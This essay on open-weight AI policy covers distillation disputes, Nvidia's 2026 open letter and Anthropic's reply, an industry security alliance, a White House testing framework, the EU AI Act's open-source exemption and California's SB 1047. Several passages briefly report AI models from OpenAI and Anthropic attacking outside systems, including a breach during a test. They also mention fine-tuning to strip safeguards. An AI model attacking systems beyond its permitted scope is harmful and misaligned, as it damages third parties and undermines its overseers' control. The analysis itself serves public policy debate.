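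*Beyond the binary*, the web version of a study from the Centre for Future Generations, reports no common standard for deciding when a company may publish weights, and proposes making openness depend on demonstrated safety. It gives the example of Anthropic flagging its Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous in chemical, biological and nuclear matters, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The example is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic still sold Opus 4, with extra safeguards, and a high general score doesn't show that R1 was equally useful to someone making a weapon. But it is fair to say that a user's protection depended on which company had built the model.

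The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In December 2025, OpenAI scored 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The average was 41. Neither Chinese company scored above OpenAI, although both publish model weights and OpenAI mostly doesn't. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

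The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks experts to grade AI companies on safety. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. Companies score higher for publishing safety frameworks and plans for controlling very advanced AI, which favors the large American laboratories that invented those documents. Chinese companies also face legal duties that a review of voluntary policies can undervalue. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called Z.AI more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products. Z.AI operates under the same laws as those peers, so Chinese regulation alone is less likely to explain the low grades.

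### The distillation dispute

American companies say that Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distilling American models. Distillation is common and often harmless, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this.

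In February 2026 Anthropic made the most specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. By comparison, in January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to teach smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason. This suggests that 3.4 million exchanges could have helped Moonshot a good deal. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek would probably have helped less, though a small number of well-chosen examples can still be valuable.

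DeepSeek has denied part of this. During *Nature*'s review of its paper, it said that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages containing text that other AI models wrote. DeepSeek made these statements before Anthropic's accusation, and they don't address it.

Outsiders can't check the American evidence properly. RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated. The House chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, but their report has a classified annex, and Anthropic hasn't published its account records. Anthropic and OpenAI would also gain from restrictions on cheap competitors. But a company is well placed to recognise thousands of fake accounts on its own service, so the basic claim is probably true, though how much the copying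 contributed is far less certain.

Distillation matters for safety because it can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. It may also leave gaps in those abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results on difficult hacking tasks, and a closed model that refuses to write an attack gives a copier no example to learn from. Z.AI's progress in September suggests that Chinese developers can close such gaps in other ways, since Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale, which would have made it harder to distill.

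### The five questions

| Question | Chinese state rules | Companies' own practice | Foreign customers' requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The state, and companies that must comply | Each company | The customer |
| Who can change it? | The Chinese government | Each company, with every release | Each customer |
| Who checks it? | Regulators, before a chatbot opens to the Chinese public | The company; outsiders once they have access | The customer's engineers |
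| What does a breach cost? | Penalties or loss of the service in China | Bad press | Possibly a lost sale |
| Has it ever stopped something a sponsor wanted? | Yes for chatbots, which had to wait for approval; no known case for weights | No known case | It has kept hosted services out of some organisations, but not the weights |

Foreign customers have the least influence over what a developer does before release, even though Chinese companies want their business. Airbnb and DoorDash paid no Chinese developer, so they could not threaten to withhold payment from one that skipped safety tests. Hosting companies now need Moonshot's agreement to sell Kimi K3, which may give them more influence over Moonshot if they ask for test results in return.

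The Chinese government could stop a release at any time, and it may be moving closer to doing so. The House chairmen cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, and *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who say the rules could change soon. Such a restriction might reduce the danger from open weights, but it could equally be a way to keep a commercial or military advantage. It would look more like a safety rule if it specified the dangerous abilities that triggered it and also applied to releases inside China.

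## Nvidia and the July 2026 open letter

Most AI developers train and run their models on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia can profit from a model regardless of who built it or how it is licensed. In July 2026, when American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in defence of open weights. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign. Nvidia and Anthropic both gave safety reasons for positions that suited their businesses.

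### What Nvidia gains from free models

Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier. Data centres supplied about 93% of it, and net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. At that margin, an increase of less than 1% in one quarter's sales would cover the cost of training a $500 million model, and few companies could recover that much so easily from something they give away.

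Huang openly links AI use to Nvidia's sales. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that great AI, wherever it comes from, leads to more use: "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers."

Closed models also run on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia gains when more people use Claude or ChatGPT. But OpenAI and Anthropic buy enough chips to bargain over the price, and both want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. A hospital that runs a free model on a few servers won't do that. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that open models could become Nvidia's main source of customers over time.

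Nvidia also builds open models, including the Nemotron family for AI agents and other families for robots, cars and health care. According to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, these models come with datasets and training techniques as well as weights, which is more than OpenAI released with gpt-oss. Nvidia gives up little by sharing them, because a rival who copies its methods will probably need Nvidia's chips to do so.

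In March 2026 Nvidia recruited eight AI companies, including Mistral and Cursor, to build open models together. They do the work on Nvidia's cloud service, and the results feed into Nemotron 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Nemotron coalition brings eight AI labs together*. Nvidia also helps fund Ai2, the developer of Olmo.

### July 2026 by date

American officials had considered restrictions well before July. PPC Land, a marketing news site, summarises an Axios report that in 2025 the Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped these plans. Stan (2026), in *US holds off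 blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a government panel later approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then made the question urgent, because it came close to the best American models at a much lower price.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 at $15 per million tokens of output, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5 |
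| About 20 July | Officials float a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models |
| 21 July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones; Huang argues against a ban |
| 24 July | The open letter appears with 25 signatories |
| 25–26 July | Google and OpenAI sign |
| 27 July | Anthropic publishes its reply, and Nvidia launches the Open Secure AI Alliance |
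| 4 August | The White House shows companies a testing framework that leaves out open models |

OpenAI's public position shifted within days. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness, but that the country needed a framework for evaluating new models and managing their risks. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban. OpenAI signed the letter that weekend.

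### The letter's safety argument

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first version of the letter, is mostly about economics. The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper for everyday work, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which would bring Nvidia more business. They don't mention restrictions on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales.

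The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of a model once they release it, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that prohibition is the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and repair weaknesses.

This is a good argument about hacking. Nvidia supports it with Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July breach by OpenAI's models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* treats the same breach as a live test of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's case for keeping control of powerful models. OpenAI's models carried out the breach during a test, so it is poor evidence of what criminals would do with downloaded weights.

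The signatories also compare open models to open source software, which public inspection can make more secure. The comparison works for flaws that hurt the user. If a researcher finds that a malicious web page can hijack an AI agent, the companies that use the agent will want the corrected version. The comparison doesn't work nearly as well for misuse, because the person running the model is the attacker and has no reason to install a safer version.

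The letter's signatories are right that closed models aren't automatically safe. Thieves can steal the weights, and outsiders may be unable to see a fault. If most customers rely on three or four closed providers, one failure can affect many of them at once. But a provider that discovers a dangerous fault can switch its model off.

### What "real and demonstrated harms" would exclude

The signatories write that openness allows for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", in contrast to an assumption that closed systems are safer. That phrase isn't one of their formal requests, but they also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Together, the two phrases most naturally mean that governments should wait for evidence of harm before restricting open models. When governments could act would then depend largely on what counts as demonstrated harm.

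| Reason for restricting a model | If a laboratory result counts | If only actual harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals have used it for fraud | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testers trained a copy until it gave serious help with a weapon | Allowed | Excluded |
| Testers couldn't rule out that it would give such help | Excluded | Excluded |

Even the looser standard would exclude the precautionary high-risk rating Meta gave Muse Spark in April. The stricter one would also exclude OpenAI's worst-case test as grounds for a restriction, however alarming the result.

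The stricter standard works reasonably well for common harms but badly for rare disasters. If a model makes phishing easier, victims and banks will notice within weeks, and the damage from waiting is limited. But suppose a public model has a 2% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths a year, yet there would be about a 90% chance of no attack in five years, so that record would barely distinguish the model from a harmless one. Once the harm was demonstrated, the developer couldn't recall the weights, as the signatories concede.

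There are still good reasons to insist on evidence. OpenAI found no malicious use of GPT-2 after months of caution, and a company that sells closed models could use imagined dangers to get rid of cheaper competitors. But testing a model before release can provide evidence before anyone is harmed. The signatories praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" in the same sentence where they mention demonstrated harms, but they don't say whether a bad result should ever stop a release.

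### Anthropic's reply

Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's position. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

Amodei also argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop the people he worries about. An authoritarian government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, and a biological attack is unlikely to come from a legitimate American business. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as intended. Weaker models from start-ups and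 universities would be exempt.

Amodei disagreed with the signatories on two points. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a very capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas building a defence would take years even in the best case.

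The example depends on how much models can help, which is still uncertain, and Amodei says testing should settle the matter. The bigger practical problem with his proposal is that testing would have to be global to be effective, including in China, as he accepts. If only American developers had to test, attackers could download a Chinese model instead. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because China would also suffer from a biological attack, but that is a hope. He also doesn't say what test result should block a release.

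### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to go public. That valuation depends on customers continuing to pay for closed models even though Kimi K3 costs less than a third as much as Fable 5.

All three of Amodei's measures would help Anthropic. Chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, at Nvidia's expense. Action against distillation would protect its models from copying. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but open-weight developers would find the tests harder to pass because they couldn't count monitoring or account closures as safeguards. This heavier burden may be justified, since open models are harder to safeguard, but it would still be worth a lot to Anthropic, which sells closed models.

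Some of Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by profit. Amodei opposed a ban that, as he pointed out, would have protected American AI companies from competition. A cynic could reply that he risked little by opposing it after dozens of companies already had. PPC Land reports an anonymous source's claim that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open models. The source named no company, so the claim doesn't contradict Amodei's denial, but it is a reason to seek evidence beyond that denial.

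Better evidence comes from Anthropic's support for rules that would bind Anthropic itself. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those terms. In June, the Trump administration had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, over a security flaw whose seriousness the company disputed. So Anthropic asked for mandatory testing knowing how much government intervention could hurt its business. It may also have expected to handle testing better than its competitors.

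### Does revenue predict who signed?

Axios suggests that a company's business model can help predict its position on open weights. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. This is slightly overstated, because Meta was already offering Muse Spark to developers, but the pattern is clear when the signatories are sorted by business.

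| Interest in open models | First 25 signatories |
|---|---|
| Sells chips, servers, cloud hosting or consulting | Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Sells products or services that can use them | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Develops or hosts them | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Meta, Mistral, Reflection |
| Invests in start-ups or lobbies for them | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
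| Other business | Arena, which ranks models; Mariana Minerals |
| Non-profit | Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

The first four rows contain 21 of the 25, all of which could expect to gain from cheap or widely used open models. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because almost every technology company now buys AI and would like it to be cheaper. The list also doesn't show who declined to sign. Airbnb, for example, runs Alibaba's Qwen models but didn't sign.

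The list of signatories kept growing. An August version of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 273 names, though these include subsidiaries such as GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, and Red Hat, which belongs to IBM. The best test of the theory is the companies that free models could hurt. Among the main American sellers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, all signed. Only Anthropic did what the theory predicts and did not sign.

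OpenAI may have signed the letter more because of concerns about government than because of support for open weights. Forlini suggests it feared that officials would decide which models companies could offer. Brockman said the company had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, soon after the administration forced Anthropic's models offline. The letter also didn't commit OpenAI to anything, so the company could still release its best models only through its own service.

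Google sells access to its closed Gemini models, but it also rents out computing power and releases smaller open models called Gemma. RedMonk thinks Google develops models partly to bring in cloud customers. Because Google would gain from free models in one division and lose in another, a theory based on revenue can't explain much about it. SpaceX is a little easier to explain, since its AI division says it plans to release the weights of its Grok models.

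Mozilla gets most of its income from search engines that pay for a place in the Firefox browser, so open AI models barely affect its business. Its long-standing support for open software better explains why it signed. EleutherAI, which signed later, is a non-profit research group that trains open models and studies how they work. Goodfire is a company, but it also studies how models work internally and needs their weights to do so. Both have as much reason to support open models for their research as on principle. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers who want safer AI can therefore support open weights for reasons that have little to do with selling chips.

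Employees don't necessarily share the views in a letter their company signs. Willison notes that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. It asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. A person can support both letters, but anyone who wants the ability to slow it has some reason to worry about releases that nobody can reverse.

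Revenue predicts who started the campaign much better than who joined it later. Once Google and OpenAI had signed, staying off the list attracted more attention than joining it, and companies gave up nothing by signing.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on the Monday after the letter. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the alliance's mission as giving defenders everywhere open and advanced tools they can trust and control. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Palantir among the founders and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. Meta isn't on Nvidia's list of partners either, although it signed the letter on the first day. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon and Visa.

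The alliance is loosely organised. Nvidia says it builds on two Linux Foundation security projects, but the foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes the foundation as joining Nvidia and the other founders. Nvidia's two announcements mention no charter, board, membership fee or procedure for expelling a member. Companies contribute software and staff time, and there is no sign of a common fund. By contrast, the Linux Foundation's other AI bodies have published rules about who votes and who pays.

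The members have produced a lot of software. Nvidia contributed NOOA, which makes an AI agent's behaviour easier to test and trace, and Garak, which checks models for data leaks and weak safeguards. Mistral released a model that detects unsafe content. Uber published parts of the system it uses to reconstruct what its agents did and why in more than 200,000 sessions a day. Not all of this work resulted from the alliance, since Microsoft had already released PyRIT, its toolkit for staging attacks on models, in 2024.

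These tools are valuable to a company that wants its own agents to behave, but an attacker can leave them out.

The closest thing to a rule is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a set of proposed guidelines that the Linux Foundation published for comment on 4 August. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped draft them. The guidelines describe a system for collecting confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, informing the people affected, looking for recurring failures, and publishing advice on preventing them. Airlines have used confidential reports of near misses for decades. Such a system could supply the evidence of harm that the letter's signatories want.

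But SAFE concerns what companies do after an incident or near miss. As Nvidia describes it, SAFE doesn't require developers to test a model before publishing the weights, and it has no penalty for a company that doesn't disclose an incident. The alliance is not known to have set any binding rules for its members. It did ask governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

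### What the government decided

An executive order of 3 June called for a way to test advanced models before release. On 4 August, White House staff showed companies the resulting framework, which the government doesn't plan to publish. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Developers can volunteer a model for a 30-day review, during which they limit their own employees' access to it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public.

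Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so excluding open models from review leaves out the ones that need it most. The usual defence is that Chinese companies wouldn't volunteer anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the government would leave out American open models, including Nvidia's and Meta's.

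The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that at the same meetings, officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. For now, the exclusion benefits the companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Fortune (2026) found that even developers of open models weren't sure whether they could submit one voluntarily.

Nvidia's side didn't get everything it wanted, because in November the administration tightened its rules on chips, which was much closer to what Amodei had asked for. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports new limits on remote access to advanced American chips and servers. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hoped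 this would discourage companies from using it without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes a group of its recommendations to finding out which Chinese models are running in the United States. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

It is hard to say how much the letter influenced any of this, because the administration may already have been moving toward the signatories' position. It had dropped several plans to restrict Chinese models before July, and one of its advisers, David Sacks, had publicly championed open weights.

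### The five questions

| Question | The alliance's SAFE guidelines | The White House's testing framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The Linux Foundation and member companies, mostly in staff time | The government and the companies that submit models |
| Who can change it? | The Linux Foundation and the alliance's working group | The White House |
| Who checks it? | Nobody named so far | Officials from several parts of the administration |
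| What does a breach cost? | No stated penalty | Possibly the government's goodwill |
| Has it ever stopped something a sponsor wanted? | No known case | No known case, and it doesn't apply to open models |

In June 2026, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. A similar order against Kimi K3 could remove it from American cloud services, but every downloaded copy would still work.

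The alliance's members include Nvidia, Mistral and Reflection, which publish weights, and many large companies that use them. The members could agree to publish the results of a malicious fine-tuning test before each release and to stop using models from any developer that refused. Nvidia would then have to delay a Nemotron release if the test went badly, which would cost it little compared with its chip sales. If Nvidia wouldn't accept even that, it would be hard to believe that safety was the alliance's main purpose.

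## The EU AI Act's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers open models, with a partial exemption, whereas the White House's testing framework is voluntary and leaves them out. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, can skip some paperwork if they release the weights under a free and open-source licence. Developers of the most powerful models get no exemption. This arrangement resulted from heavy lobbying in 2023. The European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

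### What the exemption covers

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current official text of the main duties. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for dangers that could spread widely across the EU.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
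| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The duties the exemption lifts mostly concern transparency, on the theory that anyone can already inspect an open model. The European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's preamble, says the copyright and training-data duties remain because published weights reveal little about the data. But weights don't reveal the results of the developer's safety tests either. Those would appear in the technical documentation, which has to include the results of the developer's evaluations. Outsiders can run their own tests,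 but they won't learn what the developer found or whether it ran any tests.

The recital also says that transparency and an open licence don't justify exempting a model with systemic risk. That is right, because being able to inspect a dangerous model doesn't make it safe.

It is harder to decide which models belong in this category. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

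operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use at a time × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3 did better than the Llama model on many tests, and it was the basis for R1. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but it isn't known to have done this for an open-weight model.

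### The lobbying of 2023

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no special duties for general-purpose models and no open-source exemption. In June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed requiring developers of every foundation model, its name for a large general-purpose model, to assess and reduce risks, document their work and register the model. Its text exempted free and open-source AI components but expressly denied foundation models the exemption.

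In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others asked for the Act's duties to be proportionate to a developer's means, and for the law to state that putting components in a public repository didn't by itself trigger its requirements. They got much of the first request but less of the second. A commercial developer that uploads a model for download in the EU is putting it on the market, though the duties fall on the developer, not the site hosting the files.

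Mistral, the French developer, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. It had good access to the French government through Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. Aleph Alpha made a similar case in Germany. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators refused. The compromise in December kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but limited the risk-related duties to the top tier.

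The final text is therefore more lenient on ordinary open models than Parliament's draft was, and much stricter on powerful ones than the three governments wanted. The threshold probably helped Mistral more than the exemption did, since only a few American models were thought to exceed it at the time. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral launched Mistral Large, a closed model that the open source exemption didn't cover, and a partnership with Microsoft to sell it. Some of the lobbying in the name of European open source had come from a company that was about to sell closed models, though its argument about burdens on small developers could still be sound.

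### Which licences qualify

The Act says little about what makes a licence free and open-source. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, say that anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. They allow the licence to require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms.

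The guidelines also allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular users. The Open Source Initiative would reject a licence with such terms. The Commission's position is better for safety. But an earlier paragraph of the same guidelines says a licence should allow use without any restrictions except those on credit and sharing, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably worry about which paragraph would apply.

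A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model in certain ways. It can't charge for commercial use or for use above a certain scale, require people to buy support to get the model, or offer the model only on its own site alongside paid advertising. It can sell optional services and premium versions, as long as the free model works without them. These rules suit the complement strategy well, because a company that gives away a model to sell chips or cloud hosting isn't charging for the model itself.

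| Licence | Term that matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, used for gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer | Keep the copyright and licence notices | Qualifies |
| Llama | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Doesn't qualify |
| Kimi K3 | Most hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement | Doesn't qualify |

Apache 2.0 clearly meets the licence requirement, but the developer must also publish the weights and describe the model's architecture, abilities and limitations. Llama fails because the guidelines list limits on monthly users as an example of a disqualifying term, even though Meta's limit affects only a handful of companies. Kimi K3 fails because its licence requires some businesses to get a separate commercial agreement, and payment for use above a certain scale counts as making money from the model. Muse Spark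 Open and Alibaba's largest Qwen model have similar revenue terms and would probably fail too. These are predictions based on the Commission's reading of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

The exemption is unlikely to persuade large companies to change their licences. To qualify, Moonshot would have to give up its right to charge hosting companies, and it would save only some documentation and the cost of a European representative. If a model as big as Kimi K3 is over the computing threshold, Moonshot would still have both obligations after changing the licence.

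A developer can also try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU in its licence, as Meta has done for some versions of Llama. If another company still builds the model into a product for the European market, that company takes on the developer's duties, though it may not know how the model was trained. The exclusion also does not make the model any safer for a European who downloads a copy from an American site.

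### What the code of practice asks for

The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet the Act's duties until technical standards exist. Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to developers who don't sign. Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. According to the Commission, xAI signed only the safety chapter. This suggests that xAI objected more to the chapters on copyright and transparency.

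Meta refused to sign the code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and they can expect more requests for information. Their absence affects the code's authority because these four companies are among the largest publishers of open weights.

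The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must test for help with weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. Their safeguards must withstand attackers who fine-tune the model, given how the company plans to release it. An open-weight developer can't pass by measuring refusals alone, so the requirement is close to OpenAI's worst-case test. The code suggests keeping the weights private at first as one safeguard.

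The code also takes into account that developers can't monitor how people use downloaded weights. Özcan and colleagues note that it puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Signatories must decide who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Separating these roles should make it harder for an executive who wants to launch a model to be the only judge of its safety.

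One provision applies the idea of marginal risk to closed models. A company doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the better model for free. This is sensible, but it means that one company's open release can exempt other companies' weaker models from those requirements, even if the open model turns out to be dangerous.

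### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 law that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, did not change the open source exemption. The Commission's current text marks the amendments, and there are none in Article 53, which contains the exemption. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models also took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in Europe. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. These included developers that hadn't published the required summary of training data. This is encouraging for open models,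 because publishing the summary is one of the few duties they all share.

The Commission sent the safety questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, but didn't name them. It asked how they prevent their models from being stolen, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. Two of those questions make little sense once the weights are public. It would be more useful to ask an open-weight developer what happened when it fine-tuned its model to be dangerous.

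The Commission then concentrated on closed models. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models had attacked outside systems, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The incidents were urgent, so the focus on closed models isn't evidence of leniency towards open ones.

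A shortage of staff may be a bigger problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The same report says the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made the Hugging Face breach a difficult case. In November, a group of safety organisations and researchers complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depended on what developers said about themselves. The group wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

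As of early December, the Commission isn't known to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model or ordered any such model off the market. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI doesn't get this extra time for gpt-oss, which it released three days after the cutoff.

### California's two bills

The EU rules make someone who modifies a model responsible for the new version only if the change is large. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original, which would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so the person who does it takes on no duties as a developer.

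California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, addressed this more directly. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, including harm from modified copies. This duty stayed with the original developer if someone else fine-tuned the model for less than $10 million. If the fine-tuning cost more than that and used enough computing power, the duty passed to whoever did it.

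Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up the firm had funded. Li warned that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down would deter them from sharing it. Wiener had limited that duty to copies the developer controlled, but the broader objection that the bill would deter sharing remained, because a developer can't foresee everything a stranger will do with its weights. However, developers can easily foresee that people will remove a model's safeguards, and the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. After amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The sellers of closed models were therefore divided, although all of them might have gained from a burden on open ones.

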